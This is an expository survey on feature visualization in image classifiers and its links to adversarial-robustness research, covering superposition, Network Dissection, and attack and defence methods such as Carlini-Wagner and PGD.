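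*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) tested activation maximization where independent evidence about the right answer already existed. It applied the method to a model that predicts activity in areas of the human brain, including the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces. The image optimized for this area raised its predicted activity about four times as much as a portrait photograph did, and a colour version looked somewhat like a face. A person shown this image could have guessed correctly what the area responds to. The study adds that the model need not treat the image as a face in any everyday sense, since the search had only found an input that raises the area's predicted activity more than photographs can.

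### Matching photographs instead of maximizing

If maximizing activation is the problem, one alternative is to search for an image that produces the same range of activations as real photographs, as *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) does. For a class unit, *VITAL* uses randomly chosen photographs of the class. For a unit deeper in the network, it uses the patches of photographs that activate the unit most.

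They then compare the images channel by channel, sorting the activations from all positions by size. Suppose a channel that responds to dog noses has activations of 9, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions in a photograph of one dog. An optimized image full of noses might have 9, 9, 9 and 9. The sorted lists differ greatly, so the search removes the extra noses. If the nose moved to a different position, the sorted list would stay the same, so the comparison would not push the search to move it back. This avoids the difficulty with positions in the test of Geirhos and colleagues.

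The method also has to leave out things that appear in the photographs but don't affect the unit under study. Grass behind a bird, for example, activates some channels whether or not the unit uses them. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response, computed by working backward through the network. They report that their images are more understandable than those of earlier methods, including MACO, on several measures and in a study with human participants.

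As with a generator, some of the content may not reflect the unit under study, because the method optimizes the image to reproduce the network's responses to chosen photographs. If grass appears in the result, it may be there because the unit uses it or because the relevance estimate failed to exclude it. Matching the photographs should make the image look more like the network's usual inputs, but it also makes the image less useful for finding what the unit would respond to on its own.

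## Whether single units are the right thing to visualize

Every optimized visualization begins with a choice of what to maximize. The training labels fix the meaning of a class score, but a hidden unit has no label, and a network may not represent each thing it has learned in a single unit. Szegedy and colleagues raised this doubt in 2013, in the same paper that described adversarial examples. They reported that the photographs that most activate a random combination of units look as coherent as those that most activate a single unit. If they were right, a hidden unit is no better a subject for visualization than many other combinations of units.

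### Units and random directions

Suppose a layer has two units. A photograph then produces two activations, which we can plot as a point with unit 1 on one axis and unit 2 on the other. The activation of unit 1 is how far the point lies along the direction (1, 0), called a basis vector. We can also measure along any other direction. The value along (0.8, 0.6), for example, is 0.8 times the activation of unit 1 plus 0.6 times the activation of unit 2. The table uses invented activations for a unit that responds to dogs and a unit that responds to snow.

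| Photograph | Unit 1 (dogs) | Unit 2 (snow) | Direction (0.8, 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog on a sofa | 9 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Ski slope | 0 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Dog in snow | 8 | 8 | 11.2 |
| Empty street | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

The top photographs for the direction (0.8, 0.6) would show dogs in snow. Someone who saw them might conclude that the network has a sledge dog detector, even though we picked the direction arbitrarily.

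Szegedy and colleagues compared single units with random directions in a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits and in AlexNet. They searched the MNIST test set and the ImageNet validation photographs, which the networks had not seen in training, for the images with the highest value along each direction, rather than synthesizing images. The top digits for one unit of the MNIST network were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction were nearly all 5s. The top photographs for AlexNet also seemed equally meaningful for units and for random directions. The group concluded that the space of activations as a whole, rather than the individual units, holds most of the meaningful information in a network's high layers.

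The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers judged the rows by eye and had no measure of coherence. Nearly any direction should also yield a row with a theme, as in the example, because photographs with extreme values along the same direction tend to have activations in common, and a trained network gives similar activations to similar photographs. A coherent row shows that the layer groups similar images together, but not that the network uses that particular direction. The same problem applies equally to single units, since researchers had also been interpreting them from their top images.

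### Scoring units against labelled concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a score. They assembled a collection of images with labels, most of them pixel by pixel, for objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection, and treated every region above that level as a detection. The unit's score for a concept, called intersection over union, is

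pixels in both the detections and the labelled regions ÷ pixels in either

with both counts taken over the whole collection. If a unit's detections cover 10,000 pixels, the regions labelled "lamp" cover 8,000, and 3,000 pixels belong to both, the score is 3,000 / 15,000, or 0.2.

Bau and colleagues tested each unit against 1,197 concepts and called it a detector for its best match if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. When people checked the labels for the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71% of the method's labels for units that had a clear meaning, compared with 91% of the descriptions that other people had written. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

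To test the claim about random directions, they randomly rotated the axes of the 256 units in that fifth layer, in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. In the two-unit example, a rotation might replace the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) with (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Rotation loses no information, because a following layer can undo it and give exactly the same answers. The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original, though it should have matched about as many if meaningful directions were equally common everywhere. Partial rotations also reduced the number of matches, and larger ones reduced it more.

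The two results are compatible because Szegedy and colleagues looked at only the few images at the top of each direction, whereas Bau and colleagues required a unit to mark a concept's location, and little else, across a much wider range of strong activations. The direction (0.8, 0.6) looks meaningful when judged by its top photographs, but dogs on sofas and ski slopes rank just below them, so it would be a poor detector of either dogs or snow. People who have seen only the images at the extremes of a unit's activation are also bad at predicting its less extreme responses.

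Units are plausibly special because the network sets negative activations to zero separately for each unit, so a layer treats the unit axes differently from all other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis and argues that it encourages features to line up with units but does not force them to.

The rotation experiment shows that units are better than random directions, but not that they are the best directions. The score also covers only labelled concepts. The network could still represent something important along a direction that is neither a unit nor a random choice.

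### Which units an adversarial perturbation changes

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, the same group (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) looked more closely at what units do. They analysed VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, although the training labels named only scenes. A threshold on one unit's activation separated airplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

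"Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network" tests the effect of removing units by setting their output to zero. When the four units that mattered most to "ski resort" were removed, which detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, the network's accuracy at distinguishing ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 brought it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed. With only those 20 units kept and the other 492 removed, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. So for a given class, the network depends heavily on a small set of units, and many of these detect things that people can name.

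They then altered a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly so that the network labelled it a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. Activations rose in the units for beds, sofas and people's heads, at places in the picture where none of these things appeared. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original and target classes.

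This outcome is partly built into the method, because a unit counts as important to a class if the answer depends on it, so a perturbation that changes the answer will tend to change important units. The more informative finding is that a unit that tracks beds well in photographs can also respond strongly to a faint pattern with no visible bed in it. "Bed" is then a fair description of what the unit does with photographs, but it doesn't cover everything that activates the unit. A recognizable visualization of the unit would be incomplete in the same way.

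Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, changed the units themselves to see whether this affects robustness. They measured how much a unit prefers one class as

(average activation for its top class − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two averages)

A unit whose average activation is 6 for its top class and 2 for the others has a selectivity of 0.5. In one set of experiments, a term added to the training loss raised or lowered the average selectivity of all hidden units. Networks with more selective units were harder to fool with adversarial examples, and adversarial training made units more selective. But lower selectivity made networks more robust to ordinary kinds of image corruption. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy on corrupted photographs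 from 13.5% to 17%.

A unit can have one clear meaning without being selective for a class, so findings about class selectivity don't show that networks are robust when each unit stands for one thing. A unit for snow, for example, would respond to several kinds of scene and so have low selectivity. In the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, the units that best matched human concepts were those that mattered to many classes.

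### More features than units

Many units respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explain such units with the superposition hypothesis, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the others appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse (absent from most inputs), because few of them are then active together.

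They showed that training can produce this arrangement in a very small model. Its input x is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The model compresses the list into fewer hidden units and tries to restore it:

h = Wx  
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of constants that can suppress small false readings, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. With five features and two hidden units, the result depended on how often each feature was absent. When features were dense, the model gave the two most important ones directions at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. In models of this kind, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) sets out, the directions must overlap as soon as the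 model represents more features than it has hidden units.

Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. Still, the idea might explain both mixed visualizations and adversarial examples.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two units and three features. Fur has the direction (1, 0), wheel has (0, 1), and beak has (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. The reading for a feature is the component of the layer's activation along its direction, and the network outputs the feature with the highest reading.

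| Content of the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Fur reading | Wheel reading | Beak reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fur at strength 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Wheel at strength 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Beak at strength 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Fur at 1, wheel at 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.06 |

The network is right whenever an image contains a single feature, so it would do very well on sparse data. In the last row, the image contains fur and a fainter wheel but no beak, yet the network answers "beak".

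A visualization of unit 1 would show a mixture of fur and beak, because both activate that unit. If the search limits the L2 norm of the features it adds, it adds fur and beak in the ratio 1 to 0.71. Visualizing the beak direction instead would still give a mixture, because fur and wheel also raise the beak reading. The image would show a beak with traces of fur and wheel, which accurately reflects what raises the reading but is misleading about what the direction usually represents.

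The example is also consistent with both earlier experiments. The beak direction is meaningful although it isn't a unit, as Szegedy and colleagues would expect. A direction chosen at random would usually match none of the three features, as Bau and colleagues found.

An attacker can exploit this overlap. Suppose the attacker wants to change the answer for a furry image from "fur" to "beak" with the smallest change in feature strengths. In a layer with three units and no overlap, the attacker would have to remove fur and add beak in equal amounts, which changes what the image shows. In the two-unit layer, the most efficient change lowers fur and raises beak by equal amounts, and raises wheel by about 2.4 times as much. Most of the change is in wheel, which is unrelated to either answer, so a person who saw only the perturbation would see no connection to beaks.

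A real layer could have many such overlaps, each small. If 400 other features each overlap with the beak direction by 0.05 and an attacker raises each feature by 0.04, the beak reading rises by 0.8. The small changes add up as they do in the linear explanation, but across features instead of pixels.

The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. If the three directions were 120 degrees apart, each reading would equal 1.5 times that feature's strength minus half the total strength of all three. The strongest feature would always have the highest reading, so no attack of this kind could succeed, even though the features would still overlap.

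### Tests in small models

Elhage and colleagues reported preliminary evidence that superposition makes their small models vulnerable to adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the test to models with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models on data of different sparsity, since sparser features lead to more superposition, and measured the damage from perturbations a tenth as large as the average input. Models with more features per hidden unit were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dropped markedly where the features had settled into pairs of opposite directions.

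Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training reduced the number of features per hidden unit. In an ordinary model they examined, the average overlap between features was about twice that in a robust one. Robust models often resisted attacks better than their level of superposition predicted, so they conjecture that some arrangements of features are safer than others. The 120-degree example supports this in one simple case.

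Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which the correct answer to an altered input is always known. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. This makes it possible to check that an attack has changed the network's answer without changing the correct one, which is often difficult. The network has to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer units than there are classes.

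For this network, they proved that the most efficient attack from class j to class k is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where w_j and w_k are the directions of the two classes and W_e maps the input into the narrow layer. (The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the wheel calculation above is an instance of this formula.) They then let an ordinary gradient attack find its own perturbations. These closely matched the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 is what random directions gave. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

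The same experiments suggest that attacks transfer between networks when the training data lead the networks to overlap their features in the same way. When the inputs for different classes were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network fooled another. When the data linked each class with its neighbours in a ring, all the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

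In this account, whether a feature is robust depends on which other features its direction overlaps with, whereas in the account of Ilyas and colleagues, networks share patterns that are fragile in themselves. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition can also explain why a network trained on seemingly mislabelled images learned to classify real photographs. They did not test this, but the example of the three features shows how it could work. The new classifier would copy much of the first network's pattern of readings, including the overlaps, as in the linear calculation for random labels. That pattern gives the right answer for any image with a single feature.

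### Tests in image classifiers

Outside these small models, researchers don't have a list of the features, so the evidence is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only the last layer, where each class's weights serve as its direction. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. For every successful attack, they compared the perturbation's effect on each of the other eight class scores with the effect predicted from the overlaps between the classes' weights.

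With two units for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89. One attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship, as expected from the overlaps. With ten units, the correlation fell to 0.16. The attacks in that measurement still succeeded, so these networks had weaknesses that are only slightly explained by the overlaps between classes. Stevinson and colleagues therefore conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

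The two-unit network is also an unusually poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for ten units. But a similar pattern appeared without a narrow layer. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, left the activations of a 384-dimensional layer varying in only a few directions. As the penalty increased, the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

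Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study hidden layers of ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions and rebuilds a layer's activations from a few of them at a time, so it can be used to look for features the layer holds in superposition. They reasoned that more superposition makes activations harder to rebuild. More robust networks had smaller reconstruction errors at any given number of active features, which they took as a sign that adversarial training reduces superposition.

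They write that they know of no other change in a network that would lower this error, but at least one other change might. Leavitt and Morcos cite work in which adversarial training made activations vary in fewer dimensions. Such activations could be easier to rebuild even if the features in them overlap just as much.

Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active in the last stage of ResNet-18. The average was 126 for ordinary photographs, 128 after the one-step fast gradient sign attack and 351 after a stronger attack of many steps. We would expect this pattern if strong attacks work by slightly activating many overlapping features. However, an autoencoder may also need many features to reconstruct unusual activations, whatever produced them.

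### Conflicting measurements

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, put the prediction that adversarial training reduces superposition to a broader test and found that it often fails. They too used sparse autoencoders, but instead of the error they measured how evenly a layer spreads its activity over features. If p_i is feature i's share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

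F = e^H, where H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6, because one feature accounts for most of the activity. Dividing F by the number of units gives the measure of superposition, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value in small models with known features.

They applied it to fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet-18, with tasks from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a harder set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. When a task had only two classes, adversarial training increased the effective number of features, to at most about double. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. Among single-layer networks, the narrowest lost features under adversarial training and the widest gained them. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when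 a network has spare capacity, and removes features when the task already strains that capacity.

The disagreement is sharpest for ResNet-18, which both groups studied.

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training images | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
| What they measured | Error in rebuilding activations | Effective number of features |
| Effect of adversarial training | Lower error | Up to 50% fewer features in early layers, up to four times as many in late layers |
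| What they inferred | Less superposition | Less in early layers, more in late layers |

The difference in tasks might explain part of this. Sorting photographs into 1000 ImageNet classes is much harder for a ResNet-18 than sorting small images into ten, so by the reasoning of Bereska and colleagues the ImageNet network should be the one that loses features. When they narrowed their own ResNet-18 to a quarter of its width, the growth in the late layers disappeared. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the tasks or the measures cause the conflict, but nobody has done this yet.

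Even if the tasks explain it, the CIFAR-10 result is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the superposition account. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples, in which case one would expect a network to lose features as it becomes more robust. On CIFAR-10, a network became more robust while its late layers came to hold more features per unit. The account can still hold if adversarial training rearranges features so that their overlaps do less harm, as the 120-degree arrangement does, without reducing their number. Neither group measured the overlaps in ResNet-18, and they can't be inferred from the effective number of features.

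Both measures also depend on how well the autoencoder recovers what the network represents. Bereska and colleagues warn that training the autoencoder with different settings can give different feature counts for the same network, and that their figures are more reliable for comparing networks than for counting features. They also report patterns they cannot explain, such as networks in which mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

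## How research on visualization and on robustness separated

Researchers studying superposition look for one explanation of which features a network has learned and why tiny perturbations fool it. Szegedy and colleagues also studied both subjects in a 2013 paper. In the years between, most researchers worked on one or the other. Some built attacks and defences, while others looked for clearer pictures of what units respond to. Their papers, their citations and the early authors' later work show that the two lines of research did separate, but only partly and for a fairly short time.

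### One paper for both subjects

Three of the seven researchers who wrote the 2013 paper had already published on what units respond to. Dumitru Erhan had introduced activation maximization, Rob Fergus had written *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* with Matthew Zeiler, and Ian Goodfellow had studied the invariances of units in 2009. Szegedy and colleagues cited all of this work but wrote that inspecting single units had had "relatively little utility beyond confirming certain intuitions". The images that activate a unit most show how it treats images of that kind, but not how the network behaves on other images, and Szegedy and colleagues went on to explore images close to ordinary photographs. The search for adversarial examples thus began partly as a criticism of visualization by people who had helped to start that work.

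"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared adversarial examples to hard negatives, which are images that a classifier gets wrong and that engineers put back into its training set. It suggested that training on adversarial examples might make networks more accurate on ordinary data, an argument that did not involve attackers. A small network trained on a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples misclassified fewer than 1.2% of the MNIST test digits, compared with about 1.6% for a network of that size normally and 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

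A year later, Nguyen and colleagues offered their fooling images as a way to visualize learned features. But they also warned that someone might use a pattern of static to get past a face-recognition camera without bystanders recognizing the attempt, or use background patterns on a web page to mislead an image search engine. They entered some of the images in a selective competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum, which accepted and displayed them.

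### Attacks, defences and threat models

Nicolas Papernot and his colleagues presented work on adversarial examples at computer security conferences. One of their papers described the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes as few pixels as possible. Simonyan and colleagues had applied the term "saliency map" to the gradient maps they used to locate objects in photographs. Papernot's group adapted this tool for explaining a network's answers into a way to change them.

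In another paper, Papernot and colleagues proposed a defence called defensive distillation. They first train a network with its class scores divided by a constant T before softmax, which makes its confidences less extreme. They then train a second network of the same design, again with T, to reproduce the first network's confidences instead of the correct labels. After training, they use the second network without T. On MNIST, the success rate of their attack fell from 91% with T = 1 to 0.5% with T = 100.

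Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed that this defence only stopped the existing attacks. Training with T = 100 makes the class scores about 100 times larger. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 become 500, 300 and 100, and softmax without the division by T then gives the second class a confidence of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so the gradient is also zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A milder form of this problem occurs when a search for a class image starts from a blank image and tries to raise the confidence of the class.

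Carlini and Wagner solved it by working with the raw scores, as Simonyan and colleagues had done. In place of the loss in the 2013 search, they minimized

max(Z_other − Z_t, −κ)

where Z_t is the raw score of the class the attacker wants, Z_other is the highest score among the other classes, and κ sets how large a lead the attacker asks for. In the example, an attacker who wants the third class starts from 500 − 100 = 400, and this difference responds to small changes in the image however large the scores are. Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also made adversarial examples against an ordinary MNIST network and gave them to a distilled one. With κ = 40, all of them transferred.

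They stated their assumptions as a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows and can do. The attacker knows the network's design and weights and wants a particular wrong label. The altered image must stay close to the original, with closeness measured by the number of changed pixels, the L2 norm of the change or the largest change to any pixel value. They offered their attacks as a benchmark and asked anyone proposing a defence to test it against them first.

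This definition leaves out fooling images. Carlini and Wagner mention similar cases in audio, where speech recognition systems take sounds for speech but people don't. In a footnote, they add that these sounds aren't strictly adversarial examples, because they don't resemble the input they started from.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed attack and defence in a single formula. Training should find the weights θ that minimize

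E[max L(θ, x + δ, y)]

where L is the loss for an image x with label y, the maximum is over all perturbations δ the attacker may use, and E is the average over images. Finding the maximum is the attacker's problem, and minimizing the average is the defender's.

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent as their attack. It starts from a random point within the permitted range around a photograph and takes many small fast gradient sign steps. Whenever a step leaves the permitted range, it moves the image back to the nearest point inside. For a few test images, they repeated this from 100,000 starting points. The resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the permitted range, but their losses were nearly the same. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better, and that a network trained against this one should resist them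 too.

Visualization researchers use the same kind of search for a different purpose. Erhan and colleagues wanted to know whether their search always ended in the same picture. Mądry and colleagues didn't need the perturbations to look alike, because a defender only has to know how high the loss can go.

They measured success by accuracy under the strongest attack they could find. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, their network still labelled 89.3% of the digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to eight steps per pixel value, accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 87.3% on unaltered photographs. They also published the networks' code and invited others to break them. Robustness researchers still use this kind of measure, now usually with AutoAttack. By January 2018, a survey of attacks and defences had appeared, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer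 Vision* (2018).

### Priors, toolkits and *Distill*

Over the same years, Jason Yosinski, Anh Nguyen, Jeff Clune and others studied which images activate a unit most strongly, and most of their technical work was on image priors. They published at general computer vision and machine learning conferences, where robustness papers also appeared, so the venues don't clearly separate the two fields.

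Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization* in November 2017 in *Distill*, which could publish interactive diagrams, and released their code as an open-source library called Lucid. They described two main threads in the study of how to interpret networks, feature visualization and attribution, which identifies the part of an image that caused a response. They did not list robustness as a separate thread. They also remarked that most notable papers on feature visualization present an approach to regularization, meaning an image prior, as one of their main points.

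Visualization researchers aimed for clear and varied pictures, and judged them largely by eye. Olah and colleagues wrote that searching over wave patterns instead of pixels gave pictures that "seem a lot better", but admitted that a fair comparison was hard. Three years later, Borowski and colleagues tested whether such pictures help people predict a unit's response.

The next project in *Distill* was the study of circuits, small groups of units and the weights between them that can be understood as performing a particular task. One example is *Curve Detectors* (2020), by Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Olah and others. Researchers use optimized images as one of their tools for studying circuits. In *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inside of neural networks, Räuker, Ho and colleagues observe that many successes in the study of circuits came from toy models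 and took intensive effort by experts.

### Where the early authors went

Few of the people who had worked on both subjects by 2015 continued to work on both. Goodfellow focused on robustness. In 2016 he and his colleagues showed that photographs of adversarial examples can still fool a network, and they applied adversarial training to ImageNet. That year he, Papernot and others also released a software library for adversarial attacks.

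Christian Szegedy and Erhan helped design GoogLeNet, and Szegedy later helped design a successor, Inception v3. Olah and colleagues visualized GoogLeNet. Carlini and Wagner attacked Inception v3 and could make it mislabel images by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel. So researchers in both fields were studying networks that discoverers of adversarial examples had helped design.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune continued to work mostly on visualization and surveyed it in 2019. Andrea Vedaldi, who had made class images with Simonyan, also kept studying what networks represent, first with Mahendran and later with Ruth Fong.

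Researchers in the two fields stayed in contact. Goodfellow handled the journal's review of *Feature Visualization*, and Olah and colleagues wrote that they could not have published it without him. Work in both fields also often came from the same company. Szegedy, Ilya Sutskever and Erhan wrote the 2013 paper at Google, and Google lists *Feature Visualization* among its own publications.

### What the papers cite

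Citations would be a better test than careers, but there doesn't seem to be a citation study of these two fields. The closest is *From Insights to Actions* (2024), which is about the influence of interpretability research on language processing. The reference lists of five papers give a rough idea. In the table, a reference counts as visualization if the paper cites it for work on what units or classes respond to, and as robustness if it concerns attacks, defences, or adversarial and fooling inputs. The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues and the 2014 paper by Nguyen and colleagues belong to both fields, but later citations of them count as robustness.

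| Paper | References | Visualization | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2014 | 32 | 2 | 2 |
| Carlini and Wagner, 2016 | 48 | 0 | 17 |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 29 | 0 | 23 |
| *Feature Visualization*, 2017 | 19 | 12 | 2 |

The sample is small, with only one paper from the visualization side after 2014, and some of the classifications are a matter of judgement. Still, the difference is large. Neither Carlini and Wagner nor Mądry and colleagues cite any paper for its work on visualization. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues cite only two robustness papers, by Szegedy and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, and none of the later work on attacks and defences.

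The 2014 paper on fooling images is on both 2017 lists, for different reasons. Mądry and colleagues cite it with three other papers as evidence that an adversary can manipulate an input to get a wrong answer. Olah and colleagues list it in their history of image priors as the paper that explored counterexamples and introduced blurring.

The robustness papers may leave out the visualization papers partly because the literature had grown so much. Mądry and colleagues write that by 2017 there was so much work on adversarial examples that they would discuss only the most closely related papers. The age of the visualization papers is unlikely to be the reason. *From Insights to Actions* describes a study in which most cited papers were no more than five years older than the paper that cited them, and the class images of 2013 were only four years old in 2017.

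### Reasons for the separation

Olah and colleagues knew about the connection and chose not to pursue it. Under the heading "The Enemy of Feature Visualization", they wrote that the noisy patterns an unconstrained search produces seem closely related to adversarial examples and seem to activate units in ways that don't occur in real life. They wrote that anyone who wants to understand how networks work in practice must "somehow move past them". This is the most direct reason anyone involved gave for the choice, which was sensible for researchers interested in photographs. But by treating the noise as a defect to suppress, they set aside the possibility that it shows something the network uses on photographs, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues took up two years later.

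The security framing explains much about robustness research. Carlini and Wagner motivated their work with self-driving cars and malware, and were funded partly through centres for secure computing and cybersecurity. Mądry and colleagues compared their attacker, who may use only gradients, to the attacker in cryptography, who may do only a feasible amount of computation. Someone trying to keep an attacker out needs to know whether a harmful perturbation exists, but has little reason to care what it looks like or which units respond to it.

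Some researchers were concerned with security and also interested in understanding networks, as Nguyen and colleagues were in 2014. Mądry and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples show, apart from any security problem, that networks are "not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner". In an appendix, they also examined the learned weights of their robust MNIST network to find out what made it robust.

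The two groups probably separated mainly because they used the same search for different goals. Attackers keep the image close to a photograph, while visualizers keep it natural-looking and so try to remove the patterns that attackers want. Different measures of success then kept the groups apart. Researchers who proposed a defence could compare its accuracy under attack with that of earlier defences, without having to explain what the network had learned. Visualizers had no comparable measure, and as late as 2022, Räuker and colleagues wrote that widely accepted benchmarks for interpretability did not yet exist.

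### Renewed contact

The two fields came back into contact through robust networks, whose gradients and optimized images turned out to be easier to recognize. Tsipras and colleagues described the clearer gradient maps as an "unexpected benefit" of robustness, as *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) reports. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noticed in 2014 that adversarial training made a network's weights easier to interpret, so the benefit was perhaps foreseeable, and the surprise is some evidence that robustness researchers had been thinking little about visualization.

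Etmann and colleagues argued that clearer maps come from robustness in general, not from adversarial training in particular. In their experiments, they made networks robust by instead limiting how fast the output can change around each image. They also found that the nonlinearity of real networks weakens the relation between robustness and clearer maps in some places. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, drew on both literatures, citing Mądry's paper and attack methods as well as Fong and Vedaldi's work on what filters represent.

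In 2019, *Distill* brought the two groups together by publishing the six comments on the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, some of whom had worked with Mądry on adversarial training. Goh wrote two of the comments and a year later co-authored *Curve Detectors*. Also in 2019, Shan Carter, Olah and others published a map of a network's activations in *Distill*. Räuker and colleagues list it among the interpretability tools that researchers have used to design adversarial inputs.

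Surveys began to cover the connection soon afterwards. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a survey of robustness, has a section on interpretability. It points out that most methods for counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for the network to answer differently, are adversarial attacks, and that small perturbations can disrupt most interpretability methods as well as the networks. *Interpretable Deep Learning* (2021) reports work in which robust networks relied less on texture and more on shape, as people do. It suggests that adversarial examples and gradient-based explanations may be connected simply because both depend on the gradient with respect to the input.

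Räuker and colleagues describe their survey as the first, to their knowledge, to cover the links between interpretability and a group of neighbouring fields that includes robustness. This holds at most for the whole group, since the 2020 and 2021 surveys had already covered robustness. They set out four links:

- Methods that make a network easier to interpret, such as penalizing large gradients with respect to the input, can also make it more robust.
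- Robust networks are easier to interpret.
- Interpretability tools can help people design adversarial inputs.
- Adversarial examples can themselves show what a network has learned.

The third link is particularly useful for judging visualizations. If someone uses a picture of a unit to design an input that fools the network in the way the picture suggests, the picture has passed a test that doesn't depend on how convincing it looks. Räuker and colleagues also favour a benchmark in which someone plants a flaw in a network and others try to find it with interpretability tools. That would give visualization something like the numerical measure that robustness has had since 2016. They called existing interpretability research "largely unproductive" and described the literature connecting it with robustness and the other fields as relatively sparse.

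Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who wrote that survey with two others, also worked on the fourth link. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2022) describes a search for features that make a network misclassify a photograph. The search favours features that people can see but would not take for the target class. The paper compares two patches that make a network label a bee as a fly. The patch made by changing pixels directly contains fine, noisy patterns, while the patch from this search contains a feature a person can interpret. Such a search must change the network's classification of a photograph, which activation maximization need not do. The constraint on what the feature looks like still affects which of the network's weaknesses the search finds.

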